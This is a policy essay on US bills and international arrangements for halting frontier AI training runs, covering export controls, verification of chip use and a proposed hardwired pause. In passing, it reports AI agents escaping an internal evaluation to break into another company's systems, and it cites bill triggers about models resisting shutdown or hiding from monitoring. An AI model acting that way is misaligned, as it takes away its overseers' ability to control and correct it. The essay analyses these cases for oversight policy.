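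The government did not publish its legal basis at the time. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover information as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

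Export controls were an awkward fit. A model's weights are plainly technology, but customers who use the model over the internet never receive them. A rule limited to the weights would have affected hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. Some outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled information. Remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to it.

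The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. The Secretary of Defense, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

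Both sides signalled that they wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the order did not keep this line of models off the market permanently.

The case shows that a government can act within hours using a law written for other purposes. But the letter applied only to foreigners, and it led to a full shutdown only because Anthropic's records did not show which users were foreign. A company that could check passports might have kept serving Americans a model that the government considered dangerous, and Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept training it. The government had also published no standard, so Anthropic could not show that it had met one.

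### Two bills that would create an emergency power

Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would replace this kind of improvisation with a defined power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is much longer and also covers audits and incident reports.

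| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | An incident that has happened: resisting a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from listed kinds of incident |
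| What it reaches | Model output and access; no stated power over training | Development, internal use and release |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; federal court after a final order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
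| Duty to keep a working shutdown | Yes | None stated |

Only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers training. The actions listed in the Kill Switch Act are stopping a model's output, cutting off users and shutting the system down. The Secretary "may" choose other proportionate actions, so a lawyer could argue that these include halting a training run, but a developer would certainly contest this. The bill also covers only companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a well-funded newcomer could train its first model without being covered.

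The Kill Switch Act might also not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal evaluation, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out. The government could argue that the test ended when agents entered another company's systems. The bill could settle the matter by stating that an escape from a test is not part of the test.

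The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 FLOP. The hypothetical run reaches that total on about day 29, so for the first four weeks its developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet. A court might well disagree, because the bill expressly covers development. The government's authority over RL on an existing frontier model is clearer, since the bill counts all the earlier computation. The bill would therefore cover Run B, the 20-day hacking run, from its first hour.

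The FRONTIER Act's definition of imminent risk requires the Secretary to judge how likely a disaster is, and nobody can do that well for a model in training. But the bill allows an order to depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". The Secretary could therefore order a developer to stop training until its monitoring works, which is much easier to check than the probability of a disaster is to estimate.

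Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 12 of the hypothetical run, without warning because the risk seems too urgent to wait. If the developer asks for a hearing that day, the Secretary has 30 days to decide. Taking all 30 days costs the developer about $144 million in idle chips, at $2 per chip-hour. Courts cannot review the merits until the order is final, though the developer can bring a constitutional claim at any time. If the Secretary makes the order final, it lasts another 90 days, the planned length of the entire run. Challenging the order in court does not suspend it, just as a mine stays closed while its owner appeals.

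The civil penalties may be too low to ensure compliance. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each day's delay postpones about $27 million in revenue, which is more than either bill's daily fine for a single violation. Prison is a stronger deterrent. The FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it. This would presumably include a company that rents out the data centre, which may have less reason than the developer to resist.

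Neither bill would give the government a fast response to an escaping agent. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the break-in came a little over 30 hours after the first alert. A company's own staff and software have to handle emergencies that develop that quickly. The government's order is for a developer that won't stop or that wants to restart before repairing the fault.

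The two bills would work better together. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain a way to stop a system and has officials verify compliance, for example through inspections. The FRONTIER Act adds time limits, a hearing and authority over training. As drafted they conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would be the only means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it. Adding that reference to the Kill Switch Act would resolve the conflict.

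Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by the end of November. The Kill Switch Act was with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill in December. Senator John Kennedy also planned a kill switch bill, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), but senators did not expect quick movement.

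Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lieu will join the House leadership in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the new majorities will do about AI. Members of the new Congress will probably propose some of the powers in these bills again, perhaps under different names.

### Proposals for approval before training

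Neither bill would require a developer to get approval before starting a training run. Amodei's position on this changed during 2026. In June he compared frontier models to airliners and said the government should be able to block or reverse their release. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he would limit this power to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan from the same month could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

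By November Amodei had extended the idea to training. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, summarises the proposal. A developer would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process.

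This outline falls somewhat short of a permit system, because the developer would not have to wait for approval before starting the run. The developer has to produce an assessment, and the government may then say no. If officials are slow or overworked, the run goes ahead. A legislature could turn the outline into a permit system by barring training above a stated tier until the agency has replied.

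Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a stricter rule for models that help build their successors. These models would be subject to a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This is the only part of the plan that stops work by default.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports mandatory testing but doubts that it would constrain the major laboratories, since they already test their models and let outsiders do so. His doubt is reasonable, because an agency with full legal power to block a run may never use it if nobody has decided which result counts as a failure. Legislators would need to specify this in the law, for instance by barring a run from starting if red-teamers can still get out of its sandbox.

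The AI Futures Project, a research group, has looked for domestic rules that depend less on judging individual runs. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options that they call tentative.

| Option | Rule | How officials would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement of frontier models, for example because all compute must serve outside customers | Auditors inspect what the chips are doing |
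| Compute shares | For example, at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | Auditors inspect the shares; officials measure capabilities |
| Older models only | Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Auditors check which models do the research |
| Risk limit | A maximum risk, such as 1% existential risk per month | Outside assessors judge each company's safety case |

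The compute shares are stricter than they look because they leave only 5% for everything else, including capability training. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 of them for capability training, so the hypothetical 90-day run would take 180 days. With only 100,000 chips, the run would take almost five years. To verify the safety share, auditors would check that the company publishes nearly all the code and results, which avoids arguments over what counts as safety research. Few companies would pass off their best capability research as safety research if they had to publish it.

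The nine-month rule would be much stronger than Amodei's waiting period. In the earlier example, a new model makes research 50% faster, so a developer could make its successor in 120 days with the new model or 180 days with the old one. Nine months is longer than either, so the developer would finish the successor before the new model was allowed to help with it. The rule would delay the successor by 60 days and prevent any model from interfering with the training of its immediate successor. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the successor would take 60 days with its help, so the rule would delay it by 120 days.

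Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit is the best option if officials carry it out well, because it rewards a company for choosing a safer method. They concede that it is also more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials, because risk estimates are subjective. Their illustrative limit is 1% a month. A company that stayed at that level for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and three such companies would together have about a 30% chance, far more than any regulator of aircraft or reactors would accept.

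Some members of Congress want a ban instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to outlaw the development of systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a law would cover training, but someone would still have to decide beforehand which runs might produce a banned system, and that takes the same forecasts and inspections as a permit.

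### Capture and political misuse

Opponents of a government veto often suspect that the leading companies want it for their own benefit. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. Hot Air objects that many likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) worry about a different kind of regulatory capture, in which the industry backs a weak federal law that prevents states from passing stronger ones.

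The cost of review probably wouldn't shut out newcomers. The hypothetical run costs $430 million at $2 per chip-hour, so even a $10 million review would add just over 2%. Delay could hurt a newcomer more, especially if the agency knew the large companies' staff and answered their calls first. Fixed deadlines for reviewing every application would help.

The complaint about auditors has more merit. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers only if they showed they were independent of the industry, and it would make them report their funding sources. But the largest developers would each "retain" their own verifier, so a strict verifier could lose business. It would be better for the agency to assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all developers.

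The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Zvi quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to set mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a bill that would keep state laws that are more protective, but the bill text was still unpublished a week later.

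Le Pogam also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have the power to halt it. The June order makes this a practical concern. A government that has quarrelled with a company can describe a punishment as a safety measure, and the disputed evidence may be secret.

The FRONTIER Act would make such misuse harder but not impossible. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, show the developer the evidence, tell Congress within three days and publish any final order. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer and could ignore the Under Secretary's advice. The exclusivity clause would cover only actions that rest substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. A hostile official could therefore cite some other national-security ground, as the Commerce Department did in June, and the company would have to prove the real reason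 in court.

Officials can also misuse a stopping power by declining to use it. They might repeatedly warn a company they favor for conduct that would lead them to order another company to stop. A law could expose this by requiring the Secretary to answer every verifier's referral in writing and to send Congress the refusals as well as the orders.

### Too few experts

An agency that cannot understand training runs will either approve them all or stop the wrong ones. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, relays reports that much of CAISI's staff spent a long part of 2026 under a stop-work order that barred them even from talking to other agencies. The author doubts that the administration can soon produce a good safety standard, partly because it has so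 few technical experts.

Supporters of the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act defend the use of private verifiers. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet, so competing organisations might invent better ones than a single agency would. That may be true of tests, but the government would still have to judge the verifiers, and it would face the same shortage of experts in doing so. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, which depends on thresholds and assessors that mostly don't exist yet.

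An understaffed agency can still act responsibly on failures it can confirm without a large laboratory, such as a lapsed permit, missing company logs or a failed shutdown drill. Deciding whether a trillion-weight model has crossed a threshold for biological risk is far harder. A government could therefore start with orders based on failed safeguards and add orders based on capabilities as it hires people who can judge them. Salaries are likely to be the main obstacle to hiring, because these people can earn millions at the companies they would be checking.

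### Free speech and licensing

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that an international AI regime could bring in foreign limits on what systems may say, and calls for any agreement to preserve the First Amendment. A domestic permit requirement could also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

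The regulations that the government probably used in June have been challenged in court before. In the 1990s they required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued so that he could publish his source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the courts never settled the question. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas.

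This reasoning probably does not extend to a training run. People do not read a model's weights to learn what its author thinks, as programmers can with source code. A halt to training also leaves researchers free to publish their ideas and does not take away any model the public is using. A developer that wants to publish its weights has a stronger claim. So does a developer facing an order issued because the government dislikes its model's political answers, since that order would target content. Courts have not yet decided how far any of these arguments apply.

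A legislature can reduce the constitutional risk by copying the safeguards that the Supreme Court set for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, either go to court or let the film be shown, and bear the burden of proof. The court had to rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government, as *Freedman* requires, but it allows up to 45 days to pass before a judge considers the merits, which seems long by that standard. A law that allowed a judge to review the order within a week would be easier to defend, however courts end up classifying training under the Constitution.

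### Lost ground to rivals abroad

Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, halting the leading American company for 45 days would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A provisional order followed by a full final order lasts 135 days, which would use up about a third to three-quarters. Three renewals after that would exhaust even a twelve-month lead.

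These figures overstate the national loss because an emergency order stops one company, and its American competitors are usually only a few months behind it. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn by distilling American models and might steal American methods. That effect is real but hard to measure, and it would shrink as Chinese laboratories did more of their own research.

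Short emergency orders therefore do little harm to America's international position, and a halt that prevents theft of the model weights would protect America's lead. The objection is stronger against permanent limits on every American developer, such as the nine-month rule. Such limits would be much easier to sustain if other countries accepted them too.

### What a defensible order would contain

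An order to halt a run should identify the run, checkpoints and related evaluations it covers, and state the facts behind it, including the failed safeguard or the test result. It should set out what the developer must show before resuming. Anthropic could not have known in June which repair would be enough. The order should also require the developer to lock the weights and preserve the logs.

A provisional order could last 14 days. It would cost the hypothetical run about $67 million in idle chips, compared with $216 million for 45 days. The order would lapse unless the official renewed it with fresh findings, so nobody could keep a run stopped by doing nothing. Each renewal should be harder than the last, perhaps requiring a judge's consent after the second.

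The official should get technical advice before issuing the order or, if there is no time, within three days of it. The advisers could include CAISI staff, an outside evaluator who already knows the company's systems, and an engineer from a national laboratory. None of them should own shares in a developer. The official could overrule them but would have to publish the disagreement, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The bills include nothing like this, and it would probably do more than any other change to discourage an order like the one in June.

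A judge with security clearance should then hear both sides within seven days, while the run stays stopped. The judge would only need to ask whether the stated safeguard failed, whether the order goes further than the failure justifies, and whether the government would have treated another company the same way. The judge would not need to decide whether the model is dangerous.

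## Halting runs in several countries at once

Neither the United States nor China can order a halt to a training run in the other country. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a country that stops alone may therefore lose ground to its rivals, just as a company would. Countries could avoid this by stopping together, provided that each can tell whether the others have stopped.

### When mutual stopping holds

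Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a game between a leading country and a follower about six months behind. Each chooses to pause or keep advancing. The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. Gan chose the numbers for illustration. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
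| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries prefer pausing together to racing. But the leader gets a higher payoff by advancing whatever the follower does (3.2 instead of 2.5 if the follower pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the follower advances). The follower faces the same choice, so without verification both countries race and each gets 1.0.

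Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, and the other country then restarts its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which equals the 2.5 from honesty when *p* is about 32%. Catching a third of violations in time is therefore enough to make honesty the better choice. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Leaders sometimes misjudge the odds, so it would be sensible to pay for more monitoring than deterrence strictly requires.

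The game also assumes that both governments think racing is dangerous. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely average 59 points each. Two who always develop unsafely average 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety scores higher only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. A government that believed the risk was 5% would want to race even if it trusted its rival completely, so better inspections would not change its decision.

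Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two competing firms and think it might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk, constant racing is no longer stable. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An agreement between states would therefore have to cover unreleased models.

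The threat to restart must also be credible. Gan tests a more dangerous scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Early in the pause, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race, so its threat isn't credible. It becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. Governments that fear AI most would therefore need another penalty, such as cutting off the cheater's chip supply.

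### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Even if both countries keep their word, their data centres may go on growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later would have more chips and catch up sooner. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it started when the agreement began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors have to search harder as this time shrinks, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains by avoiding a race.

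Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so near equals would need much cheaper monitoring to start an agreement.

The dates depend on invented payoffs, so they are much less reliable than the mechanism. Still, the mechanism is a problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China pause. Gan describes the plan as an agreement in 2029, a pause starting in 2035 and a restart in 2040. A five-year pause would need cheap monitoring, a limit on new chips, or both.

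*AI Breakout Time*, a forum post, takes a similar idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so other countries would have time to respond. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had reported Iran was complying. The post attributes the collapse to political pressures rather than the deal's design. That seems right, but an AI agreement would face the same pressures, and good inspections wouldn't stop a government from leaving.

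### Finding a forbidden run

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking what monitored chips are doing. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories can make them. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. But the large data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total, so knowing who owns a chip often doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search, enough for ten runs the size of the hypothetical 90-day run.

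Those chips would need power and cooling. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, by their cooling equipment. A classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site above that size and missed every smaller one in its sample. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays constant day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

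A site that generates its own power would avoid the grid but need fuel. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a self-described first draft from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that 10,000 chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need 20.

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a job to check whether it gives the result the operator reported.

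| Mechanism | What it can find | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Chips leaving the factory | Misses chips already sold | Feasible now, with few suppliers to watch |
| Register of existing chips | Owners and declared sites | Perhaps a million chips missing | Sales records cover most chips |
| Satellites | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Small sites look ordinary | Works now if nobody hides the site |
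| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Other industries look similar; needs utilities' help | Useful as a lead |
| Workload checks | Forbidden training on declared chips | Cannot see undeclared sites | Methods proposed but unfinished |

The hypothetical run's 150-megawatt site is 15 times the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Run B, the RL run on hacking tasks, uses 10,000 chips, so its site would be close to that limit.

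Restrictions on research are hard to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a country could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and apply the results on a larger, monitored one. Workload checks might then show only a permitted job that worked unusually well.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait for better technical tools. Inspectors from the United States and China could work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1987, when they agreed to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites.

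An inspector who reads a laboratory's messages, however, could learn how to train a better model, whereas one who counts missiles learns little about how to build them. Gan cites research suggesting that arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can threaten security, but leaves this risk out of the game, though it may be the largest drawback of all. A country could reduce the risk by letting inspectors question staff and examine records on site, without taking copies home.

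### Who would hold the power to stop

Three arrangements would give different countries the power to stop a run, and to block its restart.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a run | Who can prevent the stop | Who can prevent a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators under common rules | The government where the run takes place | That government, by doing nothing | That government |
| An inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The host government, after the agency's report | The host government | The host government; the agency can only withhold its approval |
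| Joint control of licence keys | Any country whose signature is required | Nobody | Any country whose signature is required |

Common rules for national regulators would be the easiest to agree on, because each government would keep control of its own companies. For the same reason, the rules would do little against a government that wants to cheat. A rival government could protest or resume its own training, but it could not stop the other country's run.

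The blog Continuations suggests a counterpart to the IAEA for data centres. IAEA inspectors routinely visit declared nuclear sites and can demand access at short notice, but the agency can't close a reactor. Its board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same powers could expose a violation by either country but not end it. Exposure would still be valuable because the other country can respond only to a violation it knows about.

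Joint keys would give an agreement more force by requiring both an American and a Chinese signature on each chip licence. Either country could then halt any run in the other by refusing to sign, even over an unrelated dispute about trade or Taiwan. Neither is likely to accept this for all its chips, but they might accept it for a small number of very large runs once chips that can enforce such licences exist.

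A workable compromise would let national regulators stop a run but require both countries to agree before it restarts. After a confirmed violation, the host government would halt the run, and only the host could veto that halt. Inspectors from both countries would then have to certify the repair before the run resumed. If the host restarted without the certificate, its rival could immediately resume too.

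### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a pause that relies less on continuous inspection. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips for approved models. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that such a "hardwired pause" could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

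One way to make such a chip is to build a model's weights permanently into its circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an existing example, the Taalas HC1, as ten times as fast as a general-purpose AI chip. Models are currently replaced too quickly for these chips to be a good investment, but a pause would make them more attractive because the approved model would stay current for years. A drawback for safety is that removing a dangerous flaw from the weights might require replacing the hardware.

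The proposal addresses the cause of Gan's shrinking response time because countries would stop accumulating chips that can train AI models. It depends on a few suppliers that governments can control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it buys its mirrors from a single German company. William Fithian, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but is still well short of doing so.

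Existing chips are a bigger difficulty. Under the proposal, countries would register them, monitor them and gradually retire them. If the register missed 1% of 20.2 million chips, the missing chips, about 200,000, would be enough for two runs of the hypothetical size. Fithian expects businesses' sales and tax records to reveal most chips. He also told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to pass off as other work. That is a good answer for companies, but a government can keep its own purchases out of public records.

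Waiting also makes the register harder to complete. The Hudson Institute quotes an estimate that the United States will produce computing capacity equal to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. At that rate, each month of negotiation adds the equivalent of about 570,000 chips to find and monitor.

The estimate of a decade depends most on how quickly training efficiency improves. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, would need 900 days to complete the hypothetical run. If better methods cut the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, the same site could complete it in 90 days after about two years. After ten years, two chips could complete it in that time. For a 90-day run to require more than 10,000 chips throughout the decade, the annual efficiency gain would have to stay below about 26%.

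A run that needed ten times as much computation at the start would be out of the hidden site's reach for about four years instead of two. Progress would also slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Nobody knows whether it would slow enough, so a ten-year pause would probably need limits on research as well as on chips. One proposal is to create internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Useful science could continue there, but any discovery that reduced the computation needed for training would shorten the pause.

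The same three authors concede in Mint that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to cooperate for so long, and that existing developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. The United States could start alone and hope to interest China, but a full ten-year pause depends on both countries being willing to take part.

### How control could slip away

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) supports keeping the option of a halt but warns that governments could lose it. The main reasons are the spread of chips, cheaper training, and distributed training, in which many separate clusters work on one model.

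Distributed training makes large runs less dependent on large buildings. If 20 sites with 5,000 chips each could cooperate efficiently, they would match a single 100,000-chip cluster, and each would be too small for satellites to identify reliably. Slow connections between sites have made this difficult, but frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or limiting their memory. Either measure would subject more universities and ordinary businesses to inspection.

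Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the higher rate, less than seven months of progress would be enough that the hidden site in the earlier example could finish the run in 90 days. The range is too wide to predict how long compute controls will last, but even at the lower rate, compute controls without research limits are poorly suited to a ten-year pause.

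A dangerous model that already exists is a different problem, because a few chips can run it and no country could prove it had deleted every copy. Barnett and colleagues concluded in 2025 that controls would then have to shift from training to use, which means monitoring far more computers. The hardwired pause would help here only if governments had also retired or secured the older chips that can run any model.

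Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they decide whether to pause. They could register existing chips, put location checks in new ones, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries that would refuse inspection. The United States and China could also tell each other where their large data centres are. These steps would be a small burden compared with a halt, and governments would need most of them to enforce any limit on training. It is hard to know how long governments have to act, because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would make a limit unenforceable.

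### The case against a pause

Neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI through regulation when Nautilus interviewed the proposal's co-authors. President Trump was the loudest opponent of a slowdown, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Wesley Holliday, a co-author of the proposal, said political will was possibly the hardest part, though a crippling cyberattack could quickly change what leaders consider reasonable.

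Some critics expect a treaty to fail even if leaders sign one. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and argues that American protection of its allies did more than the treaty to stop others. But three of the four never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. The record shows that a treaty does little to stop countries outside it. This matters less for an AI agreement that at first needs only two leading powers, but it would matter more as more countries became able to afford training.

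The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that stopping development is unrealistic and that governments should control dangerous uses instead. Governments need such controls anyway, because existing models can already do harm. But the controls look weaker as a substitute for a halt, since a thief or a hostile government that has a model's weights can ignore rules about using them.

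Other critics think a pause would be unfair. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute that builds open models, told WKAR that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever had the strongest model that day. China could make the same complaint. The estimate quoted by the Hudson Institute puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of American production, so a ban on new training chips would preserve a large American advantage. China might want something in return, such as guaranteed access to approved models and inference chips, while the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead.

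A temporary pause may also be hard to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum post, argues that people would expect a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed, and might keep extending the pause to avoid it. A hardwired pause would make the jump smaller, because most training-capable chips would be gone. But factories would need time to replace them, so large training runs might not resume for years even if every government agreed to restart.
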